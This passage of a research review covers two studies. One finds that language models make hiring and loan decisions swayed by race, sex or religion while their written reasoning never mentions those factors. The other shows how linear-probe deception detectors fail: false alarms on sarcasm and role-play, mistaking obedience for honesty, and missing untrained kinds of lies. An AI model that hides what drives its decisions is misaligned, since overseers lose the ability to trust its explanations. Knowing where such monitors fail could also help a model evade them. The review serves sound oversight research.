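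In a simple version of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Any difference favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The researchers used a keyword search and GPT-4o to check the justifications that three models gave in settings where their decisions were biased, and found none that cited race or sex as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out longer reasoning before it answers, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning for those résumés never acknowledged either.

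Karvonen and Marks found a similar effect with a less obvious cue. They replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, and models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Because a college also suggests other things, such as prestige, the researchers tested whether race was responsible. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separated Black from White people in a different set of prompts, and shifted the activity to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. This greatly reduced the preference, which suggests that the model was using the college as a sign of race.

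Karvonen and Marks chose race and sex in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that nobody had thought of. One language model reads 30 inputs and proposes features that might matter. The program then writes two versions of many other inputs, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. The feature counts as an "unverbalized bias" if it passes two tests:

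- Significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other.
- Where the decision changed, no more than 30% of the responses cite the feature in their reasoning. Dismissing it as "not a factor" counts as citing it.

The researchers use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Besides race and gender, they found features in their search that earlier studies hadn't examined. For example, QwQ-32B accepted job candidates 4 points more often if their résumés showed stronger Spanish.

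In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence said they belonged to a minority religion. In the cases where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the applicant's debt as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each reason sounds sensible alone, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by seeing both.

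The effects this search found are small, mostly 3 to 5 points, and for a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Small effects still matter to a lender or employer that handles thousands of applications. The 30% limit means that an "unverbalized" feature may appear in some of the reasoning.

These results are compatible with the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because a good average gain can't rule out an influence that changes only a few percent of decisions.

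### How a lie detector for language models works

Because written reasons leave things out, some researchers read a model's internal activity instead. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three questions about a user's request: whether it requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it requires an action that changes something, such as a booking. For four models, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the internal activity) answered all three questions correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. The same models did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the models saw four examples. It still shows that internal activity can contain information that a model doesn't reliably put into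 words.

If h is the model's internal activity at one layer, a linear probe for deception computes

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of training examples, whether or not that is deception.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make the two groups. A model receives an instruction to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, followed by the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to identify the instruction from the model's activity. Cutting the statement short keeps the probe from learning only whether the statement is true. But the instructions also differ in wording, and one asks for unusual behaviour,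 so the probe could learn those differences instead.

### False alarms on honest answers

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built for the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on pairs of instructions like those above, and the other on role-play in which characters had a reason to lie. They gave the model tasks in which it might say something false without trying to fool anyone, so any alarm from the probes was false.

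| Honest task | Probe trained on instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting a line as an actor | 87% to 100% false alarms | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

In the recital task, for example, the model plays a student and repeats a scripted excuse about a grandmother's surgery. Both probes nearly always flagged such lines. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes don't detect an intention to deceive. The probes may instead respond to role-play, false statements or deception as a topic.

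The differences between tasks hint at which cues the probes respond to. Only the probe trained on role-play flagged the peasant, who sincerely believes that the eye can see evil spirits, so falsehood alone isn't enough to trigger the other probe. The low rates for the alien and for translation offer limited reassurance. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to flag. The example translation ends with a comment on how well it keeps the original tone, and the researchers averaged each probe's output over the whole response, so harmless text like this could dilute a strong reaction to the lie itself.

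The study covers only two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues warn against applying its rates to others. The rates also depend on the threshold for an alarm.

### Obedience that looks like honesty

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoided the threshold by measuring how well probes rank answers. They used AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true answer as more honest than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe gets the order backwards.

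The researchers had three models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and again as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In this first test, a probe could succeed just by recognising which character the prompt asked for, so the second test placed both answers after the same prompt, the one asking for the flat-earther.

In a third test, the probe compares a correct answer that breaks an instruction with a wrong answer that follows it. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

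| What the probe learned to separate | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
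| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, some after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes look like good lie detectors in the first test. In the last test they all score below 0.5, and the worst rates the wrong answer as more honest about 97% of the time. A model that answers truthfully is usually also following its instructions, so a probe can learn to detect instruction-following and still appear to detect honesty.

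The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Their training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and they labelled the replies by whether they were true. Obedient replies to these questions were false, so the probe could not rely on obedience to identify true replies. The researchers say its perfect score in the third test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break the link between obedience and truth. Its result in the second test is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters with false beliefs. It also scored at least 0.9 on two other models in both tests with characters.

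However, this probe has a different purpose from the one Gupta and colleagues had in mind. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when it is playing a part, because they argue that false information can harm users whatever the reason for it. The probe is therefore correct to flag the medieval peasant's claim about evil spirits, although under Gupta and colleagues' definition the claim is an honest performance and the alarm is false. "False-statement detector" would describe the probe better than "lie detector". The improved version would probably also flag sarcasm and the game of wrong answers, though the researchers didn't test this.

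Other unwanted cues may remain. On the model Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly in the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

### Probes for one kind of deception

A probe trained on one kind of deception may miss another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a probe on kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on. About two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 when the model lied about itself in a game of persuasion, 0.56 when it hid that it knew the user's gender, and only 0.13 when it falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. New probes trained on examples of each kind of lie scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95. The model's internal activity therefore did distinguish these lies from honest answers, though a probe trained and tested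 on the same dataset may also pick up quirks of that dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe to match the kind of deception one expects. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe for Gemma 2 9B on each pair. On ten test datasets, a probe trained on the general instructions about honest and deceptive people had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe they could select in advance reached 0.721, and picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

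The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers picked each winning probe after seeing the results, so they ran two more checks. The probe they chose using half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception, so that they knew the right probe beforehand. That probe beat the general probe for 12 of the 16 kinds.

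Specialised probes can also avoid some false alarms. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admitted that the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The general probe flagged the admission as deceptive, but a probe for overt lies did not. The general probe may have reacted to the spokesperson's failure to protect the company, which would be another case of flagging disobedience as dishonesty.

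Natarajan and colleagues believe that their probes detect an intention to deceive. Changing the instructions in the training data had a large effect on performance, while changing the facts had little. But this shows only that the instructions matter, and instructions can differ in obedience as well as intention. The names of the specialised probes also need checking. In the generated data, only 8 of the 16 probes named after a kind of deception were among the three best at detecting that kind, although random ranking would have given about 3.
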